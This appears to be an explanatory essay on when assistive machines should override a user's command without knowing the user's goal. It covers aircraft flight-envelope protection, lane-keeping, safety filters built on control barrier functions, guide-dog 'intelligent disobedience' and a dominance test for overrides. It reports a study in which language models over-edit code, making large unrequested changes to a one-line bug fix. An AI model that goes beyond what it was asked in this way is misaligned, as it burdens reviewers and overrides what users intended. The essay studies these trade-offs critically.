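# When an assistant that does not know your goal should override your commands

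## What does it mean to override a command without knowing the goal?

An assistant overrides its user when it does something other than what the user told it to do. Engineers have built machines that do this for decades. On the Airbus A320, an airliner from 1988, computers between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft in normal operation. Aviation engineers call this flight envelope protection. New cars in the European Union must be able to steer themselves back when they drift over a solid lane line. Large language models, the programs behind today's coding and writing assistants, are a more recent example. A user who asks one for a small correction may get back a text or program with other changes nobody requested. Roboticists speak of shared autonomy when a person and a machine jointly determine what a device does.

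All these machines receive a command, which is what the user tells the machine to do at a given moment. They seldom receive the goal, which is the outcome the user wants.

### Three cases

A car on a straight road drifts towards the solid line on its right. A camera measures the distance to the line and the speed of the drift, and the steering system measures how hard the driver is holding the wheel. No sensor shows for certain whether the driver has fallen asleep or is making room for a lorry that has crossed from the other side. Overriding the driver here means turning the car back by steering it or lightly braking individual wheels. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) requires the car to be able to keep itself from going more than 0.3 metres over the line when it drifts sideways at 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second. At 0.5 metres per second, the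 tyre covers those 0.3 metres in 0.6 seconds.

When an airline pilot pulls the stick fully back, the nose rises and the wing meets the air at a steeper angle, called the angle of attack. Lift increases with that angle up to a point, beyond which the wing stalls and lift falls. The computers measure the angle, the airspeed and the position of the stick, but they cannot detect whether the pilot is trying to clear a hillside or has pulled in fright. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the A320's response in its report on US Airways Flight 1549, which came down on the Hudson River in January 2009. In "normal law", the standard mode of the flight controls, the computers change what the stick controls once the angle of attack passes a threshold. From then on, the stick's position sets the angle of attack, and pulling it fully back gives the largest angle the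 system allows. If the pilot lets go, the angle returns to the threshold and stays there.

In the programmer's less dramatic case, a function contains an off-by-one error (a loop or a slice that stops one place too early or too late), and the programmer asks a language model to fix it. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives an example in which changing one line is enough to pass all five of the task's tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the same tests after deleting five lines and inserting 60, including checks on the input and code to resample a curve. The researchers gave the identical input to 20 models. Among those whose attempts all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, depending on the model. Zhu, Lim and Kan use the term "over-editing" for a repair that works but changes more code than the bug required. The model cannot tell from the code and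 the request who will have to review the change, or whether an odd-looking line is there for a reason.

It is debatable whether GPT-5.4 overrode anything. The study's standard request ended with "Fix and complete my function", which set no limit on the size of the repair. An assistant's departure from a sentence is harder to measure than an aircraft's departure from a stick deflection, because a sentence is less precise than a number. Part of the trouble with assistants that work on text is that they can follow every word of a request and still depart from what the user meant.

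### What holds whatever the goal is

Some requirements do not depend on what the user wants. For example, Airbus (2023) lists the limits that its flight computers enforce in normal law, which cover angle of attack, excessive speed, pitch, bank, structural load, and minimum energy. None of these limits depends on the destination. The captain of Flight 1549 needed to keep the wing from stalling whether he was flying to Charlotte or landing in a river. Overriding commands only to keep within such limits, without estimating the goal, is constraint-only intervention. It is usually done with a safety filter, a program that passes safe commands unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with a nearby safe one.

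A lane line is a much weaker limit. Drivers may lawfully cross dashed lines, for example to overtake. The European Commission conceded that current technology has particular difficulty telling whether such a crossing is intentional, so it requires only a warning at dashed lines. It requires the steering correction at solid lines, where a driver is less likely to be crossing on purpose. The rule therefore relies on a rough guess about the driver's goal, based on the type of line and applied to every driver.

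Code has limits too. The program must run and pass its tests. But the one-line patch and the 60-line patch both meet these limits. Which patch is better depends entirely on what the programmer wants, so the assistant can learn almost nothing from the limits alone about how much to change.

### Slips, mistakes and unusual commands

A command that looks wrong may be wrong in two quite different ways, and it may also be right.

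In a slip, the person did not mean the command. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as performing an action that one did not intend. In his example, he drives home from his university planning to stop at the fish store, but the two routes are nearly the same, so he takes the habitual one out of habit and ends up "home, fishless". He excluded bad decisions and badly chosen goals. These are mistakes, in which the person meant the command and carried it out properly, but it will not bring about what they want. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, illustrates the difference with prescriptions. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble has made a mistake. Reason calls failures of memory lapses, and these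 often show up as a command that never comes. The dozing driver is close to this, since the car mostly receives no steering.

An unusual command can still be the right one. Airbus' *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023) tells crews who must suddenly avoid the ground or another obstacle to rely on the protection and apply full back stick as necessary, "without any limitation". Pulling the stick fully back looks like panic, and an ordinary flight never calls for it.

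Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnected. In the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the official investigation, the startled pilot inadvertently commanded a steep climb while levelling the wings. An accidental nose-up command can produce the same signal at the stick as one given to clear a mountain, and no sensor measures the pilot's intention.

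The surroundings do offer evidence of the user's goal. A ground-proximity alarm a second before the pull makes a deliberate escape more likely, and an indicator light suggests that a driver means to change lanes. European rules require carmakers to document how their systems detect manoeuvres that the driver probably intends, so that the systems don't correct them. An assistant goes further, and does goal inference, if it estimates the user's goal from such clues and acts on the estimate. The estimate is most likely to be wrong for an unusual command, because such a command resembles past errors more than past successes.

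If the command was a slip, correcting it lets the user do what they intended. If it was a mistake, the user meant the command and will probably resist the correction, so the assistant has to claim that it knows better. If the command was unusual but correct, the assistant should leave it alone.

### From informing to replacing

Short of taking over, an assistant has several ways to respond. In rising order of force they are:

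1. **Inform.** The A320 marks the speed at which its stall protection becomes active with a black and amber strip on the airspeed scale. The pilot may look at it or not.
2. **Warn.** The system demands attention. Airbus's H160 helicopter alerts its crew five to seven seconds before it enters a state in which the main rotor loses lift.
3. **Resist.** The controls push back, but a user who insists gets through. European rules cap the force a driver needs to overpower a lane correction at 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag.
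4. **Alter.** The system carries out a changed version of the command, as when the A320 turns "fully back" into "the largest angle allowed".
5. **Block.** The command has no effect, for example when a coding assistant declines to delete a folder.
6. **Replace.** The system does something of its own choosing.

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for a video game in which players land a small rocket. At every moment, the assistant either carries out the player's action or replaces it with its own. In one episode, a simulated player tried to fire the main engine while the rocket was tilting, and the assistant fired a side thruster instead to stop the rocket from rolling over.

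Only altering, blocking and replacing are overrides in the strict sense, because informing, warning and resisting leave the command in force. In practice, the same action can be either an override or resistance, depending partly on how the driver responds. A push on the steering wheel changes the car's path if the driver's hands are slack, but only resists a driver who is gripping the wheel. This is useful when the system cannot tell whether the driver is dozing or steering deliberately.

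The list leaves out asking the user, which would often be the best response. Norman describes an experimental text editor in which a user who typed "edit" in the wrong mode deleted the whole manuscript and then lost the ability to undo the deletion. A question on the screen would have taken a few seconds to answer and prevented the loss. A coding assistant can usually ask whether the user wants input checks as well. A car with 0.6 seconds to act has no time to ask, so its designer has to decide beforehand what it should do, without knowing the individual driver.

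### Putting a number on an action

To compare the user's action with an alternative, researchers borrow four ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The state is the situation at a given moment. An action is something one can do in it. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the odds of taking each one. The action value, written Q, is the total future reward one can expect from taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards:

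$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad s_0=s,\; a_0=a$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ is the reward at each step, and $\gamma$ is the discount, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. McMahan and colleagues treat the goal as part of the state that the person can see and the assistant cannot. They also assume that an expert takes over after the action in question, which overstates the value of a risky action that only an expert could recover from.

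An example with invented numbers shows why the hidden part matters for the drifting car. The future has two steps, and the discount is 0.9. Steering back has a reward of −1 now, because of the jolt, and carrying on has a reward of 0. If the driver wants to stay in lane, the next step is worth 10 inside the lane and 2 over the line. If the driver wants to stop on the hard shoulder, it is worth 4 inside the lane and 10 over the line. Steering back is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 to the driver who wants to stay in lane. If a wall replaces the shoulder, crossing the line is worth −100 whatever the driver wants.

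| Beyond the line | Driver's goal | Value of carrying on | Value of steering back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open shoulder | Stay in lane | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| Open shoulder | Stop on the shoulder | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| Wall | Stay in lane | −90 | 8.0 |
| Wall | Stop on the shoulder | −90 | 2.6 |

When the shoulder is open, the better action depends on the driver's goal, which the car does not know. Steering back from a wall is better under both goals, so the car can do it without knowing which one the driver has. The dominance test is the rule that an assistant should override a command only when, as with the wall, overriding is better whichever goal the person has.

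### Two ways to be wrong

An assistant can change a command that would have served the user (a needless override) or let through one that would not (a missed override). In the table, with an open shoulder, turning back a driver who meant to stop loses 6.4 points, about the same as the 6.2 lost by failing to turn back a driver who didn't mean to. With the wall, a missed override loses more than 90 points.

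Flight 1549's landing on water, which everyone on board survived, may have involved a needless override. The protection inhibited the captain's attempt to soften the landing by pulling back, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the US aviation regulator's account of the accident. According to the NTSB's report, the wing met the air at 13 to 14 degrees at touchdown, about 3.5 degrees below the maximum of 17.5 for that weight and configuration, yet the system had weakened the captain's nose-up inputs in the last 50 feet. The NTSB also noted that the protection let him pull all the way back without risking a stall, a major benefit at 50 feet with no engines.

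Flight 447 shows the other error. When the airspeed readings became unreliable, the flight computers rejected them and reverted to a mode with fewer protections, as their designers had intended, leaving only a warning. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew did not recover the plane, and all 228 people on board died. The computers had just lost some of the data they would have needed to overrule the pilot well, so the crash doesn't show that they should have done so.

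In an aircraft, then, a miss can cost every life on board, and designers accept some needless interference to avoid it. Software mostly runs the other way. If an assistant leaves a bug in place, a test or a colleague may still catch it, whereas a needless rewrite passes the tests and costs a reviewer's time on every occasion. Zhu and colleagues point out that a large rewrite can also hide new faults that the tests do not cover. (The balance shifts if the program in question controls a pacemaker.)

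Some earlier systems were trained with a penalty on every intervention to reduce needless overrides. McMahan and colleagues object that only unnecessary interventions deserve a penalty. They are right, but this requires someone who can tell which interventions are unnecessary. Needless overrides can also lead to missed ones later. Reason observes that false alarms erode operators' trust in their warning systems. The European Commission justified its leniency at dashed lines similarly, because a driver who tires of unnecessary corrections may switch the system off and lose the necessary ones too.

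## How can a system change a command as little as possible?

If needless overrides do harm, one precaution is to keep every override small. A car that has to keep a driver away from the lane edge can remove only the excess sideways speed and leave the rest of the steering alone. Engineers usually compute this minimal correction with a safety filter.

Before the machine runs, its designer defines a set of safe states, such as every position inside the lane. Then, many times a second, the filter predicts where the user's latest command would lead. If the machine could still stay safe afterwards, the filter passes the command unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the safe command closest to the user's.

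### The barrier condition

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, which measures how far the machine is from the edge of the safe set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the machine with the equation

$$\dot{x}=f(x)+g(x)\,u$$

Here $x$ is the state, $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which it changes, and $u$ is the command. The term $f(x)$ is the change that happens without any command, such as coasting, and $g(x)$ gives the effect of commands on the state. The barrier function $h(x)$ is the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter then solves

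$$u^{*}=\arg\min_{u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u-u_{\text{user}}\rVert^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

where $u_{\text{user}}$ is what the user commanded and $u^{*}$ is what the machine does. The double bars with the square stand for squared distance, the sum of the squared differences in steering, throttle and so on. $\dot h(x,u)$ is the rate at which the margin would change under command $u$. The designer picks the function $\alpha$, which is zero at zero and rises with the margin. The condition therefore lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero.

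The mathematician Nagumo had worked out in the 1940s that a system stays inside such a set exactly when the margin never shrinks at the edge. Some later methods demanded the same everywhere inside the set, which would forbid a car two metres from the line to drift any closer. Ames and colleagues call their looser condition minimally restrictive. If any control law can keep the system inside a closed and bounded safe set, some $\alpha$ exists for which the condition holds. (Nothing stops a designer from picking a stricter one.)

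Now take a car $x$ metres from the lane edge whose driver commands a sideways speed $u$ towards it. The margin is the distance itself, so $h(x)=x$, and it shrinks at speed $u$. If $\alpha$ multiplies the margin by 1 per second, the rule becomes

$$u\ \le\ (1\ \text{per second})\times x$$

At 2 metres from the line, the limit is 2 metres per second, so a command of 0.8 passes unchanged. At half a metre, the filter cuts the same command to 0.5, the closest value the rule allows. A driver who keeps commanding 0.8 feels the first correction 0.8 metres from the line. The speed then falls with the distance, and the car approaches the line without reaching it. It is 0.29 metres away one second after the first correction and 0.11 metres away after two. If a gust pushes the car 0.2 metres over the line, the rule requires it to move back at 0.2 metres per second or more.

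Changing the constant changes the feel of the system a good deal. For a driver who holds 0.8 metres per second:

| Constant (per second) | Distance at which correction starts | Sideways deceleration at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 m | 0.4 m/s² |
| 1 | 0.8 m | 0.8 m/s² |
| 4 | 0.2 m | 3.2 m/s² |

The larger the constant, the later and more sharply the filter corrects. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, give designers a similar single setting for industrial machines such as electric motors. At one extreme, the filter acts only when the next step would leave the safe set. At the other, it hardly lets the safety margin shrink. They recommend early correction for machines with slow actuators or noisy sensors.

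### States with no way out

The lane example is an easy case for the method, because the driver commands a speed and the car obeys at once, so commanding zero is always safe. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026), a critique of the field, describes safety as trivial for machines of this kind when the obstacles stand still. A real steering wheel acts through acceleration, and momentum carries the car on for a while. If the margin counts only distance, the command drops out of the barrier condition, because turning the wheel does not immediately change how fast the distance is shrinking. The designer therefore has to include speed in the margin.

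Suppose the car can slow its sideways drift at no more than 2 metres per second squared. At 0.8 metres per second it needs 0.16 metres to stop drifting, and at twice that speed it needs four times the distance. A car that is 0.1 metres from the line and drifting towards it at 0.8 metres per second is still in its lane, but it will cross whatever anyone does. If there is a wall on the line, the car is in what roboticists call an inevitable collision state. The paper *Inevitable collision states* defines this as a state from which a collision eventually occurs, no matter what path the machine follows. The definition also covers moving obstacles. The textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* gives an example in which the region made up of these states grows with the square of the speed, as it does for the car.

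A proper safe set must exclude these states. The remaining states form a controlled invariant set, meaning that from every state in it, at least one available command keeps the machine in the set. Such sets are hard to compute. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations of the inevitable collision states either are too cautious or fail to guarantee safety.

*Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) describes a program that tests individual commands instead of computing the set. At each time step, the program picks about 10,000 commands, spread evenly across the full range the user could give. For each one, a model trained on data predicts where the machine would go if the command stayed the same for the next 25 or 30 steps. The program discards every command whose predicted path becomes unsafe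 and carries out the remaining one closest to the user's. A graphics processor makes the predictions in parallel, so the procedure runs 60 to 100 times a second.

Twenty people tried the filter in simulation on a race car and on a robot that balances on wheels, with ten runs per machine with the filter and ten without. Their only task was to keep the car on the road or the robot upright. With the filter, they stayed safe significantly more often and for longer on both machines. They said they strongly preferred having it and felt little frustration. Broad and colleagues noticed that people probed the filter's limits when they had it, sometimes deliberately trying to defeat it, and were much more cautious without it.

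Broad and colleagues acknowledge that the program rejects some commands that would be safe if the user changed course a moment later, because each prediction holds the command constant. For example, it cannot distinguish a driver who turns hard into a bend, planning to straighten up halfway round, from one heading for the grass. They suggest that recalculating at every step reduces this problem, but they did not test this. The program can also accept unsafe commands, because it does not check what happens after the last predicted step.

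The system also changes safe commands slightly, because it can only choose from the commands it has sampled. Broad and colleagues say the largest such change is 0.0001 for the robot's single control and 0.0002 for the car's three, where each control has a range of one or two units. The robot's figure is right, but the car's seems too low. Spreading 10,120 samples over three controls leaves only about 22 values for each, so a safe command to the car could shift by several hundredths.

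### Sixty-six people in a maze

In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) do the hard computation in advance, calculating controlled invariant sets that remain invariant under any disturbance below a stated size. While the machine runs, their controller plans one step ahead, choosing the command closest to the user's that keeps the next state inside the set. This guarantees that a safe command will exist at every later step. Unlike Broad and colleagues' program, the controller needs no assumption about what the user will do next.

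Obstacles complicate the optimisation because the safe positions around them do not form one simple shape. A robot can avoid a rectangular block by staying to the left of it, to the right, above or below. Chaubey and colleagues give each side of each block an on-off variable and require the robot to be beyond at least one side. The controller can thus switch sides as the user changes direction. In the worst case, each additional variable doubles the computing time, but in their simulation a solution took 1.81 milliseconds on average.

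The 66 participants, most of whom rarely used a joystick, guided a small disc through a maze with five blocks. Goals appeared one at a time. The joystick set the disc's acceleration, so the disc kept rolling after the user let go, and hitting a block sent it back to the start or the last goal reached. Everyone did the task with and without the controller, after two minutes of practice each time. One group used the controller first, and the other used it second.

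| Outcome | How Chaubey and colleagues measured it | Result with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Task load | Six survey questions on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, success, effort and frustration | Better on all six (p < 0.001, except time pressure at p < 0.05) |
| Trust | Agreement with "I felt safe avoiding obstacles" | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Perceived control | Agreement with "The agent accurately followed my actions" | Higher (p < 0.001) |
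| Performance | Completion time and collisions | Faster (p < 0.001), with no collisions |

The performance result is solid, because Chaubey and colleagues timed the unassisted runs only on collision-free paths, so delays from crashes did not count against those runs. The trust and control results rest on one survey item each, and the trust item is really about feeling safe. The control result is odd, because the controller was designed to make the disc follow the joystick less faithfully. The researchers had predicted only that the rating would not fall. Perhaps people felt less in control during the unassisted runs because the disc jumped back to the start when it crashed.

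Participants' comments suggest why they were faster with the controller. One reported choosing a "more aggressive (and shorter) route" with it, and without it a slower route and being more ready to stop. This fits what Broad and colleagues saw. People adapt to a filter, so a designer cannot assume that they will drive as carefully as before. Participants who used the controller first took longer when they later steered alone than those who began alone, even though they had already practiced in the maze. Chaubey and colleagues read this as possible reliance on the controller.

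### Closest by what measure?

"The closest safe command" has no meaning until someone decides how to measure distance between commands. Steering comes in degrees and braking in metres per second squared, so comparing them takes an exchange rate. In *BIG-CBF* (2026), a filter for mobile robots, the exchange rate is a matrix of weights $H$, and the quantity to minimise is

$$(u-u_{\text{user}})^{\mathsf T}H\,(u-u_{\text{user}})$$

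Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle with any mix of extra steering and extra braking that adds up to 1 on some common scale. If the designer weights the two equally, the smallest correction is 0.5 of each. If the designer weights changes in steering four times as heavily as changes in braking, the smallest correction is 0.2 of steering and 0.8 of braking. Both are minimal corrections of the same command, but the driver would notice the difference.

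Engineers may choose a distance measure for reasons that have little to do with what drivers notice. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, show that for some machines a suitable measure reduces the optimisation to clipping commands at a limit. That is a good reason for an engineer to prefer that measure, but it isn't evidence of how the correction feels to the driver.

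A designer also has to choose between correcting rarely and correcting slightly. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a racing simulator with 83 people. One filter, of a type engineers call "least restrictive", left the driver alone until the last possible moment and then took over completely. The other made the smallest change to the driver's command that would keep an estimate of future safety from falling too fast. Both filters used the same neural network to judge danger. A third group drove without help.

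The smallest-change filter intervened for more of the session than the last-moment filter but made smaller changes. It was active for 30.3% of the session, against 19.7%, and its average change to the driver's input was 0.184, against 0.305, on controls that run from −1 to 1. Drivers clearly preferred the smaller corrections. They felt more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied, and the two filters did not differ significantly in safety. Drivers using the smallest-change filter also did not differ significantly in their sense of control from people driving without a filter. Part of this preference may come from the last-moment filter's clumsiness, because Oh and colleagues had trained its emergency driving without any reward for smoothness.

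Another weakness of the smallest correction is that it always lands exactly on the boundary of what the safety condition allows. *CSF* (2026), a filter for programs that generate motion, offers an alternative by letting its designers set a number between 0 and 1. At 0, the filter makes the smallest correction. Higher values move the result closer to a known safe reference, but also further from the original proposal.

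### Small corrections that defeat the purpose

In the earlier example of the drifting car, one possible driver wanted to stop on the hard shoulder. When the car is half a metre from the line, the filter reduces this driver's command by only 0.3 metres per second. It keeps reducing the command as the car gets closer, so the car never reaches the shoulder. A small change to the steering can therefore completely defeat the driver's purpose.

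Robots without a human user can fail in a similar way. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) simulates a point travelling to a target with a round obstacle in between. The program combines a pull towards the target with a barrier condition around the obstacle. From several starting positions, the point moves to the side of the obstacle facing away from the target and stays there. On that side, the pull towards the target points straight into the obstacle, so the barrier condition cancels it entirely.

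*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes the problem more generally. A controller that always reaches its target may no longer do so after a safety filter is added. The filter can create several dead ends, some of which draw the machine in, and their number depends on the controller and the barrier function. If an obstacle leaves a hole in the safe set, the best possible result is a single unstable dead end, which the machine can leave with a slight push.

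Reis and colleagues repaired their program by rotating the pull so it never points straight at the obstacle. This works because the program has the target, but a filter without the goal has no basis for choosing which way to go around the obstacle.

Defenders of filters can reply that the person at the controls makes up for the filter's lack of information about the goal. Someone blocked by an obstacle will soon steer to one side, and the filter will let that command through. Participants in Chaubey and colleagues' study got through a maze this way, and faster than without help. I don't think this reply works for the driver who needs the shoulder, because the filter's limit rules out the shoulder and no series of permitted commands leads there.

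### The price of a cautious model

A filter also interferes more when its model of the world is more pessimistic. If a lane camera can be wrong by 0.2 metres, a careful designer subtracts 0.2 metres from the margin, which lowers the speed limit at half a metre from 0.5 to 0.3 metres per second. The filter still makes the smallest correction that its safe set allows, but the set is smaller. Chaubey and colleagues had this problem when they tested their controller on a real robot arm, which had to carry a 19-millimetre peg through 32-millimetre passages, with 6.5 millimetres of clearance on each side. Allowing for position errors of up to 3 millimetres reduced the usable clearance to about 3.5 millimetres, but the user still steered the peg through.

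Recent work tries to recover some of this space. Wabersich and colleagues build the barrier function directly from a controlled invariant set, so they don't lose the space that a smoother, smaller approximation would leave out. Their method covers only linear machines with convex limits, so it would not work for a maze like Chaubey and colleagues'. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) switches off the barrier condition beyond a chosen distance from the limit. In the lane example, a swerve at 2.5 metres per second breaks the rule at 2 metres from the edge, although the driver still has time to straighten up. A filter that acts only within the last metre would not intervene at that point, but the designer has to be sure that one metre is enough to stop the drift.

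Sometimes no safe command exists because the safety condition requires more than the actuators can deliver, so the optimisation has no solution. Mousavi and colleagues provide tests that a designer can run beforehand to find the region where the filter can always find a safe command.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, took a barrier-function filter up in a modified F-16 fighter in September 2024, with a human pilot whose job included trying to break the limits. Their filter tests whether a rehearsed escape, a level 180-degree turn, would still work from the aircraft's current state. It then blends the pilot's command with the escape:

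$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{escape}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h)}$$

Here $h$ is the smallest margin along the escape, and $\beta$ sets how late the blending starts. Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot flies the aircraft, but $\lambda$ reaches 1 at the limit and the escape takes over.

Blending avoids a computationally demanding optimisation, but it is not strictly a minimal correction. Because $\lambda$ depends on where the aircraft is and not on what the pilot commands, the filter also alters safe commands near a limit. Blending can also be dangerous if nothing checks the result. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, point out that mixing two collision-free commands can produce an unsafe one. If a user steers left of a post and the assistant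 steers right of it, the average goes into the post. They therefore apply the barrier condition after the blending. With the filter, participants in their virtual-reality study reported more trust and less interference than when they controlled the robot unaided.

The F-16 completed all 14 test points and stayed within its altitude limits and airspace boundaries. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real aircraft's response is more complicated than the simplified model's. The filter also stepped in earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control passed back and forth. Singletary and colleagues chose to accept this motion rather than damp it by taking more control away from the pilot near the limit.

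## When is an override right whatever the user wants?

Even the smallest possible correction can take away the one thing the user wanted, as when it keeps a driver who needs to stop off the hard shoulder. The dominance test is meant to prevent this by allowing an override only when it is better for every goal the user might have.

### At the kerb

A blind person with a guide dog stops at the kerb, listens, and says "forward" when the traffic is moving parallel to the crossing. Trainers teach the dog to ignore commands that would endanger its handler, so if a car is turning into the crosswalk or running the light, the dog stays put until the way is clear. *Seeing Eye Dogs*, by the US guide dog school The Seeing Eye, calls this "intelligent disobedience". The dog doesn't need to know whether the handler is going to the bank or the dentist, because being hit by a car would stop the handler from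 getting to either.

Trainers have guide dogs practise this refusal. Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023) describes a drill on a quiet side road in which the handler says "forward" just before a car pulls in front, then praises the dog for disobeying.

The dog's refusal is easy to justify because it delays the handler by only a few seconds. Once the car has passed, the handler can repeat the command. The dog may also have noticed something the handler missed. Electric cars are hard to hear, so Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* advises handlers to reassess the traffic before repeating a command if their dog hesitates.

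Other kinds of helpful disobedience require knowing the user's goal. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, imagines a guide robot whose next turn is safe but leads to a crossing too dangerous to use. The robot can propose a better route only if it knows where the handler is going. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, include identifying the handler's aims and recognising their plan among the five stages of disobeying well, though a dog can skip both when it refuses to walk in front of a car.

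*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) turns the scene at the kerb into a two-player game. A leader proposes each step, and a follower obeys or refuses. Refusing leaves everything as it was. The leader can recognise a step that reaches the goal at once, but only the follower can tell other safe steps from dangerous ones. The follower earns a point for refusing a dangerous step, loses one for refusing a safe step or obeying a dangerous one, and earns nothing when the leader reaches the goal. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that if a safe route exists, the leader still reaches the goal when both play their best, so the follower can attend to safety alone.

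Hornig and Mirsky's game can also contain what they call safety traps. In a trap, no available step reaches the goal, and every harmless step leads to another state in the trap. The follower can refuse dangerous proposals there forever, collecting a point each time, while the leader never reaches the goal. Hornig and Mirsky assume that the surroundings never change, but on a real street the car drives on and the dog's refusal ends.

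### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the case for overriding without knowing the goal has four premises:

1. The user's real goal is among the goals the assistant considers.
2. For each of those goals, the assistant can tell which of two actions serves it better.
3. The assistant's action serves every one of them better than the user's command does.
4. The user loses nothing merely by being overridden.

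If all four hold, the override is better for the user, whatever the goal. The dominance test gets its name from decision theory, where one option dominates another when it turns out better in every case.

McMahan and colleagues, whose rocket-landing assistant appeared earlier, turned the test into a formula. For each possible goal, their program compares the action value of its own action with that of the user's. It records +1 if its own is higher and −1 if it is lower, and then averages over the goals:

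$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{sign}\Big(Q(s,a_{\text{assistant}}\mid g_i)-Q(s,a_{\text{user}}\mid g_i)\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the part of the state that the assistant can observe, $g_1$ to $g_n$ are the possible goals, and $A$ lies between −1 and 1. The assistant overrides only when $A$ equals 1, which means its action is better for every goal. If the goals form a continuum, such as all the points a robot arm can reach, the program samples 1,000 of them. The calculation then takes about 3 milliseconds.

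### Three drivers on one road

In another version of the drifting car example, with new invented numbers, debris on the shoulder would probably burst a tyre. A burst tyre would ruin the journey of a driver who wants to drive on, and would be almost as bad for one leaving at the next exit. A driver with a failing engine needs a tow truck anyway and mainly wants to get off the road.

| Driver's goal | Value of steering back minus value of drifting | Sign |
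|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 100 | +1 |
| Leave at the next exit | 98 | +1 |
| Pull onto the shoulder | −6 | −1 |

The score is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3, so the assistant does not override. If it instead averaged the values, with equal weight for each goal, it would get (100 + 98 − 6)/3 = 64 and steer back.

The averaging rule is hard to dissuade. Let $p$ be the probability that the driver wants the shoulder, with the rest split evenly between the other two goals. The expected gain from steering back is then

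$$99(1-p)-6p$$

which reaches zero at $p = 99/105$, or about 0.94. Even if nine drivers in ten wanted the shoulder, the rule would still steer them away from it.

The strict rule can be just as rigid in the other direction. If only one driver in twenty wants the shoulder, refusing to steer back gives up nearly 94 points on average to spare that one driver a loss of 6.

The strict rule has the advantage of needing less information. The averaging rule requires a probability for each goal and points that mean the same thing under different goals. Somebody has to decide that a ruined journey is worth 100 points and a missed emergency stop only 6, and the driver with the failing engine may disagree. Under the strict rule, the assistant only needs to know which action is better for each goal taken separately.

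But checking only the sign ignores the size of the benefit. A gain of 0.01 under every goal triggers an override, and an error of 0.01 in the estimated values could make such a gain appear where none exists. McMahan and colleagues found that their estimates were poor in states the program had not encountered in training, until they started training episodes from random positions. Their rule does not require a minimum gain under every goal, which would be a further safeguard.

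### Robot arms and rockets

To get the action values, the researchers trained an expert program that was given the goal. They then recorded 10 million of its actions, deleted the goals from the record, and trained the assistant on the remaining data.

The assistant generates its alternatives with a method from *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023). It adds random noise to the user's command, then uses a neural network trained on expert actions to remove noise, which produces an action resembling an expert's. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much noise is added. More noise makes the action look more expert, but moves it further from the command and from what the user wanted. In one simulated task with a target on each side, the user always wanted the left one, but at the highest settings the system went to each target equally often.

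Yoneda and colleagues apply this correction at every moment. The 17 people in their study landed the rocket in 32% of attempts with assistance and 2% without. *FlashBack* (2025) makes the same kind of correction in a single step, again without predicting the goal. McMahan and colleagues apply a proposed correction only when it passes the dominance test.

They began with three simulated users: the expert program itself, a "noisy" user that mixed expert actions with random ones, and a "laggy" user that often repeated its previous action. In Reacher, a simulation in which a two-jointed arm has to touch targets, the noisy user's hits rose from 1.6 to 3.3 a minute with the rule. The laggy user barely improved, from 8.5 to 8.7, and the expert stayed at 18.8. With constant assistance, none of the three hit any targets. McMahan and colleagues suggest that the assistant could not work out the exact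 target from the commands.

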